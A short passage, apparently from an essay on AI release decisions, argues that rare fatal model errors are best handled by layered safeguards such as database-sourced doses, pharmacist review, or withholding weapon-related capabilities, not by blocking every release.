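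A strict reading of the last cell would block every release, because no affordable test can rule out a fatal answer at a rate of one in a billion. The developer can instead make sure that a single model error is not enough to cause the harm. If the service takes doses from an official database, or a pharmacist checks them before the patient sees them, someone can correct a wrong answer to the misspelt query. For weapon instructions, the developer can block or withhold the capability until targeted tests and safeguards give stronger evidence. In both cases, the limited release then tests whether the safeguard works.
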